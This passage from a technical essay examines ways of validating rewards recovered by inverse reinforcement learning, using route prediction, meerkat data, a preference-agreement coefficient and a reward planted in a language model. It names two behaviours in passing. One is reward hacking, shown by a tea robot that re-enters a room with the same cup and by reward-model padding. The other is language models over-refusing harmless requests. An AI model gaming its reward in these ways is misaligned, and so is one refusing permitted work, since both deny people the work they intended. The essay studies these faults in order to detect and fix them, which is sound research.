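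The study gives much weaker evidence about which IRL method is best. The new method beat the next-best one by 0.23 percentage points for driving (p = 0.051) and 0.18 for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). The paper calls both differences significant, although neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

#### Wrong rewards that predict well

A reward can predict well on familiar cases and still rank new ones wrongly. Suppose every hilly road in a town is also slow, so that the valley route takes 10 minutes and the hill route takes 15. One reward subtracts 1 for each minute, and another subtracts 12 for each hill and ignores time. Both predict the valley route for every trip, so testing them on more held-out trips over the same roads can't distinguish them. If the town then opens a 7-minute road over the hill, the first reward predicts that drivers will switch to it, and the second predicts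 that they will stay in the valley.

Splitting the Google Maps trips by date does not remove this problem, because the training and evaluation trips use the same roads. A separate number for each segment can reflect that drivers avoid a road but not why, and it gives no prediction for a road that did not exist when the trips were recorded. Also, when drivers follow the app's directions, their routes reflect what it recommended, so a reward that copied those old recommendations could score well without describing what drivers want.

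Barnes and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they applied the reward trained for each region to the other regions. Accuracy fell, which they interpret as evidence of local preferences. The rewards could also have adapted to quirks in the local map data. The test does not distinguish between these explanations, which have different consequences for a newly built road.

#### Meerkats in a zoo

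Held-out prediction is harder with little data. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* applies its method, PIRO, to simulated robots, where it does well, and to twenty 12-minute videos of meerkats in a zoo. The state is which of ten zones the animal is in and how many other meerkats are near or far. The 25 actions are 15 behaviours plus moves between zones. PIRO learns one policy for all the animals from 30-step stretches.

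The paper scores each method by how closely its simulated meerkats match the real ones in how often they visit each zone. PIRO had the lowest error, followed closely by AIRL and IQ-Learn. But the case study describes no held-out animals or videos, so the result may show only how well each method fits its training data.

Visit frequencies also leave out most of what a reward should explain. A meerkat that changes zone at every step and one that changes every ten minutes can spend the same share of time in each zone. A reward with no term for other meerkats could reproduce the observed shares even if real meerkats mainly follow the group. It would then give wrong predictions if the keepers removed half the animals. Predicting each next action on held-out videos would be a stricter test, because it would show whether simulated meerkats respond to their neighbours as real ones do.

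### Agreement with people's rankings

People who cannot write down a reward can often say which of two outcomes they prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the reward ranks the same pairs by return. The coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

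where P is the number of pairs that both put in the same order, Q is the number they put in opposite orders, X is the number tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In one example, a robot's task is to carry a cup of tea from the kitchen to the sitting room and then switch itself off. The first reward in the table gives 10 each time a cup enters the sitting room, −1 for each minute the robot is on, and −5 for breaking the cup. The second adds −5 for a spill and gives −8 instead of −5 for breaking the cup. Future rewards are not discounted.

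| Trajectory | Person's rank | Return, first reward | Return, second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full cup in 2 minutes | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| B: full cup in 6 minutes | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C: half-spilled cup in 2 minutes | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| D: waits in the kitchen for 6 minutes | 4 | −6 | −6 |
| E: breaks the cup after 1 minute | 5 | −6 | −9 |

Five trajectories make ten pairs. The first reward agrees with the person on seven, reverses B and C, and has ties for A and C and for D and E. Its coefficient is therefore

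σ = (7 − 1) / √((7 + 1 + 2)(7 + 1)) = 0.67

The second reward orders all ten pairs correctly and scores 1.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes the coefficient. In tasks that run forever, shaping cannot change it if the two trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise, some shaping can reverse the ranking of a pair.

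#### Perfect agreement with a bad reward

The second tea reward is still bad. A robot trained on it can enter the sitting room with the same cup after 2, 4 and 6 minutes, stepping out in between, and then switch off. This returns 30 − 6 = 24, three times as much as the best trajectory in the table. None of the five trajectories includes this behaviour, so the coefficient cannot detect the fault. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking different kinds of trajectories, for example from agents partly trained on several different rewards. That helps, but a new policy may still produce behaviour that nobody thought to include.

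A ranking of definite outcomes also does not determine how gambles should be ranked. Suppose a short cut over a wet floor leads to trajectory A 80% of the time and to E 20% of the time. Its expected return under the second reward is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 9 = 4.6, so the robot would choose it over the slow, safe delivery, which returns 4, but many people would not. The definition therefore lets people rank probability distributions over trajectories as well as single trajectories. In a similar example in the paper, adding one gamble to three definite outcomes lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.67.

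#### How much agreement is enough

The number of comparisons needed seems to depend on the task. In a 4 × 4 grid world, coefficients computed from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. In a racing game, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient predicted success reliably only above a certain number of preferences. The paper's main experiments collected at most 40 preferences per run, so it concludes that the coefficient probably did little to help them.

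Few studies use human rankings. In the first study by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners who saw the coefficient chose the better of two rewards 93% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw only the rewards. But the "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficient came from the task's own score. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgements. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated lunar lander, and 11 practitioners then tuned eight reward weights to match those judgements. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the target 63% of the time for the six practitioners who saw the coefficient and 20% for the five who did not. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

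The same paper also trained rewards directly on people's judgements. In Hopper, the training data averaged 5,700 pairs for each person. Policies trained on the resulting rewards had returns of about 1,011, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the built-in reward, so fitting thousands of preferences was not enough to produce a fast hopper. Part of the gap may be because people wanted something other than what the built-in reward measures.

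#### The coefficient in place of training

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses the coefficient as its main score, but computes it against a known reward instead of a person's judgments. Its method, EARS, uses a language model to propose reward features, such as the share of a population in critical condition. It then makes up trajectories with different feature totals and learns weights from preferences between them. In one insulin-dosing task, EARS and a language model that wrote the reward directly received the same realistic description of the goal. The EARS reward scored 0.85 and the directly written one scored 0.27.

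The paper doesn't train policies because training in these simulators takes a lot of compute and finding an optimal policy is intractable. The coefficient also takes the whole ranking into account, not only the behaviour at the top. But the 500 trajectories in the test came from a policy at successive stages of training on the true reward, so they are unlikely to include attempts to exploit a mistake in the learned reward, such as carrying the same cup in and out. A coefficient of 0.85 is therefore good evidence that the reward can rank ordinary attempts at the task, but weak evidence that it is safe to optimise.

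In some of the experiments, information about the test also leaked into the preferences that trained EARS. The true reward cannot score made-up trajectories, so the researchers fitted a substitute that could, using the true ranking of the same 500 test trajectories. The insulin result above does not have this problem, because a language model supplied the preferences from the written description.

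*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) also uses the coefficient to compare learned rewards with a simulator's own. Its method scores 0.63 on a standing humanoid, where four other methods score between −0.01 and 0.35. But on a running cheetah it scores 0.60, and three of those four score above 0.8.

In IRL, rankings are also hard to interpret because the person who ranks the trajectories may not be the demonstrator. A supervisor's ranking of a nurse's shifts reflects what the supervisor values, so if the recovered reward disagrees with it, the reward may be wrong or the nurse may have different priorities. When the demonstrator is an animal, such as a meerkat, its own ranking can't be obtained.

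### Inspecting what the reward responds to

Inspecting a learned reward may reveal a mistake that no test case covers. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Eric Michaud, Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell used saliency methods, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output, and found that learned rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment. They also warned that these methods are often sensitive to changes in the reward that do not matter. For example, if potential shaping uses a potential that depends on the tea robot's distance from a window, the reward depends on the window at every step, although the window affects none of the robot's best decisions.

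Inspection succeeded with the Google Maps rewards. Barnes and colleagues looked up the road segments with the largest corrections. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the recovered reward gave that segment a large positive correction. In Spokane, the map allowed driving through a row of flexible posts, and the reward gave that segment a large negative correction. Held-out scores had shown that these corrections improved predictions, but the researchers had to inspect the segments to learn that the corrections compensated for errors in the map.

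An inspector could also easily misread a reward like the Nottingham correction. Its large positive value on a gated road cancels a penalty that should not have been there, but seen alone it suggests that drivers like gates. With 360 million parameters, people can check only the most extreme values, so they would miss a small error repeated on every road.

#### Removing a feature to test its meaning

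Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, go further by changing what they find. They study language models tuned to score well with a reward model, a separate network that rates responses. After recovering a reward from such a language model's behaviour, they split it into a sum

R ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + c

in which each f measures how strongly a response shows some learned feature, only a few features are active at once, and each ω is a fixed weight. They then collect responses known to earn high scores without being good, and flag features that add much more to the reward there than usual. For excessive length, they flagged 22 features. Another language model summarised the text that activated each one, and the summaries fell into four groups: needless elaboration, repetition, caveats and padded lists.

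An intervention can test whether a label like "padding" is right. Beigi and colleagues retrained a model with a penalty on the features flagged for excessive caution. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. These results are better evidence that the flagged features caused the needless refusals than the labels are.

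The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so it can explain a fault that someone has already noticed but is unlikely to find a new one. Inspection also misses faults in rewards that respond to the right things in the wrong way. For example, every term in the second tea reward looks sensible, but it gives reward for each entry instead of once for each cup. A list of features would not show this fault.

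### Planting a known reward in a language model

When the expert is a person or animal, the recovered reward can never be compared with the true one. A compromise is to train a realistic system on a known reward, hide that reward from the IRL method and see how much of it the method recovers. Tests that train a simulated robot as the expert work the same way, but a realistic system is much closer to those that users want to understand.

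Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, separately on each of five published reward models. Their IRL method sees only responses from the models before and after tuning. It assumes that tuning changed the probability of a response τ to a prompt x according to

π_after(τ | x) = π_before(τ | x) · exp(R(x, τ)/β) / Z(x)

where β says how strongly tuning held the model to its old behaviour and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is impossible to compute directly because it sums over every possible response. The method avoids it with a guessing task. For each prompt, it takes one response from the tuned model and four from the original, and trains a reward network to pick out the tuned one. With β set to 1, the probability that response i is the tuned one is

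exp(R(x, τᵢ)) / Σ exp(R(x, τⱼ))

because Z and the original probabilities appear in every term and cancel.

This determines the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. If the recovered reward gives one answer a score of 3 and another a score of 1, the scores can be compared only if both answers are to the same prompt.

#### How closely the rewards matched

The table compares each recovered reward with the planted one. Pair agreement is the share of response pairs that both rewards rank in the same order, and top-tenth overlap is how much their highest-scoring tenths overlap. For the last column, GPT-4 compared answers from a new model trained on the recovered reward with those from the original tuned model. A score of 50% would mean that GPT-4 preferred neither model overall.

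| Planted reward | Spearman correlation | Pair agreement | Top-tenth overlap | Wins after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8% |

The paper's introduction gives the correlation as at least 0.89 in every case, but 0.89 is the highest Spearman value in its results. These rewards reverse about one pair in seven. Without ties, the trajectory alignment coefficient is twice the pair agreement minus 1, so the rewards would score between 0.68 and 0.76 on it.

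The retraining results are good, though less precise than they look. On average, retraining raised the planted reward by about 94% as much as the original tuning had. Beigi and colleagues also point to a low Kullback–Leibler divergence between the retrained and tuned models, 0.024 in one comparison. But the divergence between the untuned and tuned models was 0.046, so retraining roughly halved a difference that was already small.

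A method that trained directly on the two sets of responses, without a separate reward network, came slightly closer to the tuned model's behaviour on every measure. Matching that behaviour is therefore weak evidence of reward recovery here too, and the experiment's direct comparison with the planted reward is more valuable.

#### What this shows when no one planted the reward

A method that fails to recover a planted reward probably can't be trusted with an unknown one. Passing the test is weaker evidence that a method can be trusted, because planting a reward also makes most of the method's assumptions true. One reward shaped each model, through training that roughly matches the formula, and the researchers had the model from before tuning. Commercial language models usually go through several stages of training with different objectives, and a human demonstrator has no earlier copy without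 preferences to compare with.

The planted reward also helped to justify the settings. The correlation was 0.79 with paired responses to 5,000 prompts and levelled off at 0.89 with 50,000. Reducing the reward network to a quarter of its size lowered the correlation to 0.78. A user without the true reward could not measure these differences, and would have to choose settings using a proxy measure or trust that those chosen in planted cases also work in their own.

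The planted reward may not be the right answer, because tuning is imperfect and a model may learn only part of what its reward model scores. Suppose the reward model values both accuracy and politeness, but the language model improves only in politeness. A recovered reward that mentions only politeness would describe the model correctly but score lower when compared with the planted reward. Some of the reversed pairs may arise this way, and others may be real mistakes by the IRL method. The difference matters to someone auditing what a model has learned, but a correlation cannot show it.

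A wrong reward can also pass this test, because it only covers the kinds of response the two models produce. The recovered reward may give a high score to text that neither model would write. A more demanding test would start with a known reward, recover it, and compare the known and recovered rewards on responses from a model trained hard to exploit the recovered one.
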